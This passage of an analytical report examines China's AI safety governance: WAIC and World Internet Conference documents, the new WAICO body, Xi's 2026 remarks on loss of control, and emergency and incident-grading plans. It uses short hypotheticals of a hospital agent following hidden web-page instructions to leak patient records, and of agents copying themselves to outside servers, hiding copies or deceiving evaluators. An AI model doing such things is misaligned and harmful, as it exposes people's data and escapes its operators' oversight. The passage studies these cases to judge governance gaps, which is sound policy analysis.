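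The diplomatic reading fits the association's record better. Its best-documented work in 2026 was a discussion with foreign guests, and the organisers announced no joint test of a Chinese model. Diplomacy has some value, because countries that want to recognise each other's safety tests need someone to talk to. It has also raised the standing of Yao, Xue and Zhou in China, where they were already advising on policy.

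So far, progress has come from the members' own laboratories and TC260 rather than from the association itself. A director and a budget would be modest signs of change. A rule requiring developers to give the association their most capable models before release would be decisive, since even its best testers currently depend on what a company chooses to share or publish.

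## The World AI Conference and the World Internet Conference

The Chinese government presents its ideas on AI governance to the world at two large annual forums. WAIC, in Shanghai, combines a trade fair with a high-level diplomatic meeting. The World Internet Conference (WIC), which the CAC organises, covers cyberspace governance in general. At both, ministers and invited leaders speak on the main stage, while specialists meet in smaller sessions and committees. The specialists talk far more about weapons and loss of control than the main-stage speakers do, although the official documents from Shanghai came closer to reflecting these concerns in 2026.

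### The Initiative of October 2023

Much of the official language at these forums goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. China (2025) later included the full text in a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology. The initiative consists of 11 proposals, and Chinese diplomats have repeatedly returned to what it says about human control, equal rights and blocs.

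Under the fifth proposal, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase appears in a sentence about explainable models, accurate data and traceable technology, and the text does not describe how control might fail. Another proposal gives all countries an equal right to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", which includes both poor countries and one-party states. China also opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, along with "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. American export controls on advanced chips are the obvious target, though the text names no country.

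The document also calls for countries to work together against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that exploit AI. It does not specify what such groups might do with AI, so both a phishing campaign and the creation of a new pathogen would fit. It is more specific about politics, opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order".

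### Three years of WAIC documents

The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 has five parts, one of them on safety. That part begins by attaching great importance to AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection", then covers hacking, malware and the use of AI by terrorists. The declaration replaces the Initiative's sentence about permanent human control with a narrower promise to use AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision".

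The change from "secure" in the Initiative to "safety" in the Declaration is only in the English translation, since both Chinese texts use 安全性.

WAIC's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. Its English text (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025) has 13 points. Point 10 covers safety and proposes risk assessments, a testing system, sharing of threat information, emergency response, and more research on making models interpretable. Other points also contain safety measures, such as technical guidelines for open-source communities. The point on capacity building proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, alongside joint laboratories and training courses.

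The plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles but mentions neither terrorists nor human control. Concordia AI found its safety proposals detailed but doubted their practical effect, because the conference, rather than the central government, had issued the plan and no public body was responsible for carrying it out. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) promotes the plan as one for open sharing, bold experimentation and fewer technical barriers, and does not mention testing or emergency response.

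The Chair's Statement of July 2026 is the first of the main WAIC documents to deal with frontier models by name. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) prints its 15 points, four of which concern security. Point 7 brings back the requirement that AI always remain under human control. In point 8, the conference recognises that frontier AI potentially threatens finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It wants leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", build in guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. Point 9 requires clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and ways to trace their behaviour. Point 10 repeats the call for cooperation against terrorists and adds a call for emergency mechanisms "on a global scale".

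| Document | Devoted to safety | Devoted to development, adoption and capacity building | Closest approach to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | 5 of 19 paragraphs | 7 paragraphs | Malware; terrorists using AI |
| Action Plan, 2025 | 1 of 13 points | 8 points | Shared threat information and emergency response |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 | 4 of 15 points | 6 points | Frontier models and critical infrastructure; limits on agents |

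The rise from one point to four exaggerates the change, because the 2025 document put many measures into a single long point. The change in content is more important, because a regulator who wants to work on frontier models can now quote a document from a conference that Xi Jinping opened. The Statement is still milder than Xi's speech, in which he used the term "loss of control". Neither the Statement nor the two earlier documents mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

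Point 8 is mainly about cybersecurity. UN diplomats use the phrase "security of and in the use of ICTs" for cyber threats between states, and the four sectors listed in the point are common targets for hackers. The demands on companies are vague because the text doesn't specify which guardrails are "necessary". No delegation signed the Statement, so no government took on a duty to check whether companies comply.

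Chinese commentators have not treated frontier risk as the Statement's main subject. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao Xu (2026) sorts the 15 points into four dimensions. One is the balance between development and security, a standard pairing in official language.

### Rules for agents and a plan for development

On the opening day in 2026, the CAC also proposed a non-binding international initiative on AI agents, mainly to let agents from different companies and countries work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) summarises its proposals for common identification methods, technical interfaces and communication rules, with technical and financial support for developing countries. The safeguards include cybersecurity, ethical requirements, respect for human dignity and rules for moving data across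 borders. MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) adds that safety governance should cover an agent's lifecycle.

These proposals could make agents both safer and more dangerous. Suppose a shipping company's agent in Shanghai arranges a delivery with a port's agent in Brazil. With shared identification, the port could check who is responsible for the Chinese agent, and an agent that had copied itself to an unknown server might have no valid identity to show. But common interfaces would also give a hijacked agent a way into many more systems. The safeguards in the two summaries are mostly ordinary cybersecurity and data protection measures. Guarding against an agent that deliberately evades its operators would require different ones, such as a tested way for other systems to cut it off.

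The initiative also has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference. This principle is easy to apply to content, since each government can decide what an agent may say within its borders. It works less well for an agent that can break into foreign networks, because the country with the weakest rules could put all the others at risk.

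The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans investment, and other departments published a separate plan for international AI cooperation that day. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source and AI applications. Costigan quotes a line from the plan about providing scientific "public goods" to the Global South, the term Chinese diplomats use for developing countries. China therefore has a powerful agency running projects for the development side of its diplomacy, but the Chair's Statement makes no agency responsible for its points on frontier models.

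### The first safety plenary

Specialists in frontier risk took part in WAIC before these documents reflected their concerns. In July 2024, Concordia AI held a forum there where Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and others discussed safety research, testing, guidance, international cooperation and the limits of current safety methods. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC that year and 16 in 2025, when the conference had more than 100 smaller forums in all.

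The number barely changed in 2025, but one of WAIC's three flagship sessions focused on safety for the first time. CnAISDA hosted the session, a three-hour plenary called "Development and Safety". Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. He called the rapid development of AI a "double-edged sword".

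But CAICT left these weapons out of its risk report four months later, and the Chair's Statement the following July also omitted them. Evidently, a senior expert can raise a danger in a prominent session without getting it into the next official text, even when his own organisation writes that text.

On the main stage, the engineer Zheng Nanning warned about loss of control, a subject he had not previously discussed in public. He had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, on AI that April. Zheng argued that AI already shows some ability to improve itself. Once it runs its own training, he said, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would weaken human oversight. Fourteen months after this speech, TC260 expressed a similar worry about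 the speed of AI in version 3.0 of its framework.

At the same conference, China hosted a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. The science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and the AI gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges there. Safety was on the agenda, but the official account did not emphasise it.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, spoke publicly about his main fear, loss of control of AI. He also met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, and a vice-minister of science. Officials published only general remarks on safety from these meetings, so it is unclear whether Chen and the vice-minister engaged with that fear.

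### Expert sessions in 2026

Concordia AI called its 2026 event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan, American scholar Alondra Nelson and UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Concordia AI identified open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance as the main themes of the discussion.

Open weights and self-improvement belong in the same discussion because both can take away the chance to correct a mistake. Developers can't recall open weights, and a model that helps design its successor may pass on a hidden flaw before anyone has finished checking it. If an open model could also improve itself well, anyone with enough computing power could continue the process, whatever the original developer decided.

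Tsinghua University held another forum on 18 July, which drew more than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities and companies, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Speakers at a session on AGI cooperation put forward an unusually practical idea modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions while remaining rivals. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes the idea in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of eyewitness accounts by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026).

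The United States and China could keep their different laws but use the same terms for AI incidents, the same reporting form and the same thresholds for urgency. If an American laboratory reported that a model had broken out of a test environment, its Chinese counterparts would then know what had happened and how serious it was. Shared tests could help each side check the other's results. Several people Graylin met also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He found them willing to cooperate but doubtful that Washington would keep its side of an agreement.

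Many of the other sessions dealt with more everyday questions. Samm Sacks of New America heard people discuss whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports that AI applications had the most forums, followed by computing power, and that safety discussions were moving from harmful text to autonomous agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI noticed more talk of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which point 8 of the Chair's Statement also covers.

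### Two accounts of the same conference

Two Asia Society observers at WAIC 2026 formed different impressions of how China understands AI safety. Paul Triolo thought that this understanding had begun to widen from social stability to include loss of control, cyber operations and CBRN. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still defined safety as security and control of information. He found little attention to weapons misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities.

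Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because they were mostly describing different people. Triolo focused on Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and other institutions that study frontier risk, which have grown quickly. Graylin focused on regulators and on developers, who told him they already found the rules burdensome. Graylin's account is more useful for predicting what a company will have to do next year, while Triolo's is more useful for judging whether China has people who could test a dangerous model if the government asked them to.

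Triolo also pointed out the limits of that expertise. At WAIC, Zhou Bowen presented a plan to test models and agents continuously, from development to use, including how they behave when using tools. Shanghai AI Lab has the engineers to do this because it trains large models itself. But this also means it would be evaluating its competitors, and it has no clear power to demand their models.

Graylin advised foreign negotiators to talk about criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and expected proposals about runaway systems to fail. The WAIC documents support the first half of his advice, since three of the four texts since 2023 mention terrorists. He may be too pessimistic about loss of control, because the Chair's Statement includes permanent human control and limits on agents, which would give a negotiator a starting point.

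### A report at the World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference produced the most complete treatment of frontier risk at either forum. It describes itself as an international organisation, founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing (World Internet Conference, 2026). In November 2025, one of its expert committees released a report on a global framework for AI safety. Zeng Yi led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed.

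According to AI Safety in China, the experts warned that rapid progress in AI endangers international security "and even human survival". They cited cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons and missiles, and loss of control as systems approach superintelligence. None of the WAIC documents names all of these dangers.

The experts wanted countries to agree, through the UN, on which uncontrollable risks threaten humanity, and to restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons research. Governments would share testing tools and warn one another of dangerous results. For the worst cases, they proposed emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment.

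Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can copy itself to outside servers and hide the copies. Under such a system, the laboratory would report the finding, testers in other countries would try to confirm it with the same tools, and governments would then activate the emergency procedure. The laboratory would stop its experiments, and companies elsewhere would hold back similar models.

The last step is the difficult one because the UN cannot order a company to stop. Each government would need its own legal power to do so. China's filing process does not give the government this power over models in internal use, and Zhou Hui's "safety valve" is still a proposal.

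The report also objected that only a few countries take part in joint tests of frontier models, and called for a broader system under the UN. This agrees with the Initiative's principle of equal rights, and poorer countries have good reason to want warning of a danger that could reach them. But wider participation increases the chance of a leak, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is itself sensitive. Countries could receive the warning without seeing the test questions, but someone would have to decide what each country sees.

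The report received no apparent attention in the main sessions. AI Safety in China found that the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety at all. Officials choose what goes into a readout, so specialists may have raised the subject in the room. But officials evidently did not think this report worth presenting as a message from the leadership.

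The report may still have influenced the CAC, which runs the conference. The report's phrase about risks to "human survival and development" closely resembles a principle in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published under the CAC's guidance ten months later. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because TC260 had already adopted a principle on preventing loss of control two months before the conference. The same small group of experts advises several of these bodies, so the shared phrase may have come from any of them.

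### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The largest new institution from either forum is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at WAIC in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Brazil. At least five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

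In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Its members still promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

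The founding agreement allows work on frontier risk but does not require it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the aim as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The word "safe" could cover standards for hospital software as well as tests for dangerous abilities.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Chair's Statement gives WAICO the task of bridging the "AI divide" by helping developing countries build and use AI. These descriptions do not include testing frontier models, reporting serious incidents or coordinating an emergency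 halt.

WAICO's emphasis on development also reflects what many governments want. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva less than two weeks before the signing, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building. A government with few computers and AI engineers has an obvious reason to care more about access than about superintelligence.

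Critics focus on China's motives. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, though she doubts it will succeed until a wider range of countries joins. The law professor Magliveras (2026) places it in a contest between the United States and China, where setting the world's AI rules would be a considerable prize. Graylin agrees that China intends to compete, but finds that WAICO's programme largely matches the UN's aims for poorer countries. He therefore recommends that Western governments take part as observers instead of boycotting it.

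WAICO's membership limits what it could do about frontier models even if it tried. No major Western democracy has joined, so American developers would have little reason to follow its standards. Chinese developers might, especially if they wanted to sell to the other members, but the CAC can already give them orders directly.

WAICO could contribute more by helping its members defend themselves. Chinese open-weight models reach countries where nobody screens orders for synthetic DNA and the electricity company has few security staff. Xi announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If some of those places went to people who would screen DNA orders or protect electricity companies, capacity building would reduce the harm that a terrorist or a runaway agent could cause.

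## Party leaders on human control, and emergency planning

Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. By then, officials had spent more than a year adding AI to the emergency response system China uses for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Party leaders' wording had changed in steps since 2024, and specialists disagree about how significant the latest change is.

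| Date | Speaker or body | Key words | What they referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum | 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish a system for overseeing AI safety" | AI |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, Davos | 灰犀牛, "gray rhino" | Unchecked competition in AI |
| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo session | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应, "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" | AI |
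| January 2026 | Xi, Politburo session | 技术失控, "loss of control over technology" | Future industries in general |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi, science conference | "双刃剑"效应, "double-edged sword" effect | Frontier technologies such as AI |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, WAIC | 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control"; 防范失控, "forestall loss of control" | AI |

### From the Third Plenum to the science conference

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, approved a long list of reforms. The list's only clause on AI oversight is in a passage on public safety, beside cybersecurity and close to food and drug safety. The Central Committee did not name any danger that the new oversight system should guard against, so the CAC could comply by checking chatbots for banned content.

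A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for the next five years because the plenum had included a clause on it. Concordia AI reports that the essay recommended preventing the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

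Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and one of China's seven top leaders, used stronger language at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He spoke of a "gray rhino", a large and likely danger that people neglect, unlike a "black swan", which almost nobody expects. Ding also compared safety to a car's brakes, since a driver who can't rely on them won't accelerate with confidence on a highway.

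Concordia AI considers Ding's use of "gray rhino" significant because top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and when they used it about finance, government action tended to accompany it. But Ding was describing disorderly competition between countries. China had its own reason to complain about that, since American export controls were holding back its companies. He warned that a race might produce dangerous systems, but he didn't describe how such a system might behave.

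The Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, discussed AI at two study sessions that spring. The February session was on public security, and Xi grouped AI with disaster prevention, cybersecurity, and workplace, food and drug safety. The annual Government Work Report, published in March, mentioned large models and embodied AI but not AI safety.

The April session was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary. Xi spoke about achieving superiority in AI, improving Chinese chips and software, and speeding up scientific research. He also called for new laws and for the monitoring, warning and response systems quoted in the table. He repeated those three terms in January 2026 and at WAIC, each time explaining more clearly what the systems were for.

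The January account included loss of control, but it covered much more than AI. The Politburo was studying "future industries", including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. Xi wanted officials to prepare for technology out of control, breakdowns in ethics and abuse of data (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用). The first term would cover a runaway robot, but also an engineered microbe that escaped from a factory.

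The public did not see these words for four months. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi only tells officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). The phrase about control appeared when *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the full speech in an issue that CGTN (2026) dates to 1 June. A term's absence from a Politburo summary is therefore poor evidence that the leaders did not discuss the subject.

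Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, was the invited lecturer at the Politburo in January. He had warned about CBRN misuse at WAIC in 2025, while his think tank had assigned a medium-low priority to self-aware AI that escapes human control. The summary does not record which view he presented.

On 8 July 2026, nine days before WAIC, Xi told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. He asked officials to track new technologies and their uses closely. The speech's opening, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), is more celebratory and lists AI first among the fields where China has made major original achievements.

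### The four questions at WAIC

Near the start of his WAIC speech, Xi put four questions to the audience. The official English shortens them, so the translations here are more literal:

1. 当机器开始思考,人类如何与之相处? When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?
2. 当算法参与决策,安全如何保障? When algorithms take part in decisions, how can we guarantee safety?
3. 当技术挑战伦理,治理如何跟上? When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
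4. 当鸿沟不断拉大,普惠如何实现? When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The first question relates most closely to frontier risk, because people would need an answer before building a machine more capable than themselves. But it uses 相处, an everyday word for getting along with colleagues or neighbours. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati connects the question with the leadership's hope that humans and machines will work together and raise economic growth.

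The second question could apply to a bank refusing a loan, a hospital choosing a treatment or an agent running a power grid. The third is about rules that lag behind technology, the problem that China's ethics reviews address. The fourth is about poor countries' access to AI, which Xi answered by offering training places and cooperation centres. Two of the four questions could therefore include loss of control, but a listener could understand both without thinking of it.

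### Inherent and derivative risks

Xi's second point was more specific. He asked countries to take seriously the 内生和衍生风险 of AI, officially translated as "inherent and secondary risks", though "derivative" is closer to 衍生 than "secondary".

TC260's safety framework uses the same two terms, one for risks from the technology itself and the other for wider effects on society. Xi's next sentence covered the framework's third class, application risks, without naming it, by calling for the prevention of "abuses and malicious use". His speechwriters probably had the official classification in mind.

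Arcesati takes the word "inherent" as a sign that Xi might be worried about flaws in how models are designed. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, reads the pair as risks internal and external to AI systems. She finds that they overlap with Western worries about misalignment, control and misuse.

Xi's wording alone is weak evidence of concern about AI escaping human control. The version of the framework current in July 2026 counted biased data and foreign export controls among the inherent risks, and escape from human control among the derivative ones. An official could use both of Xi's terms correctly while thinking mainly about chips and jobs.

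The demand to keep AI under human control is better evidence, and so is a sentence near the end that loses part of its meaning in the official English translation. There, Xi wants countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese uses the construction 越是……越要 ("the more this happens, the more we must do that"), so a closer translation would be that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. That ties the pace of safety work to the pace of technical progress, much as Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab does with his 45-degree line.

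Another translation makes Xi sound more cautious than he was. In the English version, China places "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but the Chinese phrase, 发展和安全并重, gives development and security equal weight. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

### AI in the national emergency plan

China's government had begun preparing for AI emergencies before Xi asked for a response system in April 2025. On 25 February that year, it released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which replaced one from 2005 and added AI safety to a list of risks to monitor. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies.

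Zhang and colleagues conclude from this list that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. That is possible, but inclusion shows only that officials want to watch for a danger. The list also includes unusual movements in financial markets, most of which cause no deaths. The plan is stronger evidence of how the authorities would organise a response, since it brings AI into a system with established chains of command, drills and powers to move people and supplies.

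The Emergency Response Law divides that system into four phases. Officials prepare for emergencies, watch for warning signs, respond when an emergency occurs, and repair the damage afterwards. TC260 applied the same four phases to AI in a practice guide for companies that provide generative AI services. It issued a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025.

Under the guide, a company sets up a response team, trains it and holds drills. It monitors the model's inputs and outputs in real time, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, the company grades the incident, contains it and reports significant cases to regulators, then investigates and updates its plans. Practice guides such as this one are not binding.

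### Grading an incident

AI Safety in China describes three main types of incident in the guide: illegal or harmful content, data security failures such as leaks, and attacks on the AI system. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing cybersecurity standard. The company then assigns the incident one of four levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society.

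| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None given in the newsletter's summary |
| 4 | General | None given in the newsletter's summary |

Chinese authorities have warned about attacks that manipulate AI agents through hidden instructions. In a hypothetical example, an agent that arranges appointments for a group of hospitals reads instructions an attacker has hidden on a web page, then sends the medical records of two million patients to a stranger.

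1. **Type:** the result is a data leak, so the company treats it as a data security incident, although an attack caused it.
2. **Importance:** medical records are highly sensitive, and patients depend on the service. This is high.
3. **Business loss:** the hospitals have to book appointments by telephone for a week. This is moderate.
4. **Social harm:** two million people lose their privacy, and some may face blackmail, but the state is not in danger. This is high, though short of the top.
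5. **Level:** the incident closely matches the example for level 2, so the company grades it "major". It suspends the agent, reports the leak, repairs the fault and reviews what happened.

The procedure works well here. But suppose no attacker is involved and the agent leaks nothing. While trying to finish a long task, it installs a working copy of itself on a rented server outside the hospitals' control, and an engineer happens to find the copy the next day. Appointments continue, the hospitals lose no money, and no patient suffers. All three measures are low, so the company would probably choose level 4, if it could find a suitable category at all.

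The second incident would worry a frontier safety specialist far more than the first. The grading depends on damage, which is sensible for a flood or a leak but misses near-disasters. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions because the next one might kill hundreds of people. TC260 could account for near-disasters by adding a fourth measure, such as whether the operators could still find and stop the system.

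AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guide and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks. The guide classifies a model sharing hacking techniques as a content incident, alongside banned political speech. The level 1 example is also about content, so TC260 had not yet revised the grading to fit "preventing loss of control", the fifth principle of the safety framework it published the same month.

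### Attaching frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose filling this gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance and promises to test for them and to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches them. Zhang and colleagues compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and much of emergency planning to a fire escape.

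The hospital agent shows how a policy would fit into the four phases. During preparation, the developer would name self-copying as a dangerous ability and require any model with it to run without open internet access. In the monitoring phase, the developer would test each new version for the ability, while companies that rent out servers would watch for unauthorised copies. If a copy appeared, the server company could cut off its computing power. Afterwards, investigators would look for the cause without assigning blame, because engineers are more honest about mistakes when they do not expect punishment.

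Zhang and colleagues would make this binding through the CAC's filing process. A company would submit its safety policy with its other documents, and its model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risk as well as the existing test for 31 risks. The company could run the tests that Shanghai AI Lab has already developed. The policy would have to include several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company would have a plan before a model reached them.

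The proposal also draws on foreign rules with reporting deadlines. California requires large developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. Under the EU's voluntary code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

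Filing is a practical choice because the CAC already has the power to hold back a model. But filing would leave out models that a company keeps for its own engineers, and new abilities are likely to appear in those models first. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty into a future AI law, which could cover them.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. A developer can only set a threshold for a danger it has thought of, and a company that audits itself may under-report. Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to write such promises into law.

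Chinese regulators have shown they can act quickly on a smaller scale. When the agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and shut them down if necessary. The same steps would help with a more dangerous agent, as long as it did not resist them.

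### What leaders mean by loss of control

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers never intended. She accepts that Xi's mention of loss of control was new, but she sees no convincing evidence in his speech or other policy signals that he meant misalignment.

Part of her evidence is an essay published in *Qiushi* just before WAIC, which seems to be "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans" (15 July, under the pen name Wen Ping). The essay asks whether people will give up their own judgement and submit to algorithms, and whether workers will become mere appendages of data labelling. It quotes Marx on machines and Confucius on the gentleman who is "not a vessel", meaning that a person should be more than a tool with one use. It proposes laws, ethics review, corporate responsibility and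 public education as remedies, and does not mention models that evade shutdown.

The essay strongly supports Arcesati's view that the Party understands human control broadly, but it is weaker evidence that the leaders reject the narrower concern. Shanghai AI Lab's definition of loss of control also includes people gradually giving up oversight, and an official who no longer questions an algorithm's advice is less likely to notice when the algorithm is pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence is also weaker because Wen Ping is a commentator and the essay came out two days before Xi spoke.

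Regulators' own use of the term adds to the doubt. The Straits Times reports that the May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Listed with those problems, the phrase sounds like a technical fault for engineers to fix.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group believes the leadership's position has changed because Chinese models have caught up. When they lagged behind American ones, she argues, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Beijing needs to engage with other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She cites how early safety came up in the WAIC speech and the attention Xi gave it at the science conference the week before.

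Her explanation accounts for why attention grew better than for why it began, because the Third Plenum and the first TC260 framework both date from 2024, before DeepSeek's models had convinced foreign observers that China was close behind. Some further evidence of a change does come from the security establishment. CICIR's essay of December 2024 left out loss of control, but in an interview the following autumn Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, named it as one of two global dangers, along with a confrontation between great powers that misjudge each other. These are the views of different people at one think tank, so they show only that the subject had become acceptable to discuss there.

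Lu doesn't know whether the change is sincere. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a call for AI red lines in 2025. Chinese leaders have a commercial reason to reassure people like them, since China wants other countries to adopt its models. Even an insincere speech could be useful, because officials and foreign negotiators can quote it.

Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the Asia Society observers at WAIC, reported that regulators were still focused on controlling information. He also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of their own. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power will cut back on testing. The shortage is real, but companies that want more chips also benefit from this argument.

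Graylin's account is compatible with Lu's, because a leader can change his language while the officials who inspect chatbots keep using the same checklist. Lu agrees that China still emphasises the safety of applications and asks little of foundation model developers. Graylin relies on private conversations, which outsiders can't check, but the published tests support him, since none of the 31 risks in the filing process is loss of control.

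Several later events bear on the dispute:

- **August 2026:** Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. This is a small step towards the laws that Xi called for, but research creates no duties.
- **13 September:** Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was worried about frontier models, but as a danger from abroad, which fits the older security meaning of *anquan*.
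- **14 September:** TC260 listed models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions among the inherent risks in its new framework, and repeated Xi's line on secure and controllable AI.

The new framework is the best answer to Arcesati's doubt, because a body working under the CAC described the alignment problem plainly and connected its work to Xi's speech. The framework shows how the regulator's experts understand the speech, though they may read more into it than Xi intended. It does not overturn Graylin's finding, because it is voluntary and the filing test has not changed.

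Xi most likely uses "loss of control" to mean any technology that escapes control by people and the state, and a model that doesn't follow instructions is one case among several. A meaning this broad could support serious work on frontier risk, but it also lets a ministry ignore that risk. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of industry. A revised incident guide would be another useful sign, especially if it covered what a company should do when an agent has harmed nobody but is no longer under its operators' control.

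## Cyber-capable models, open weights and calls to slow down in 2026

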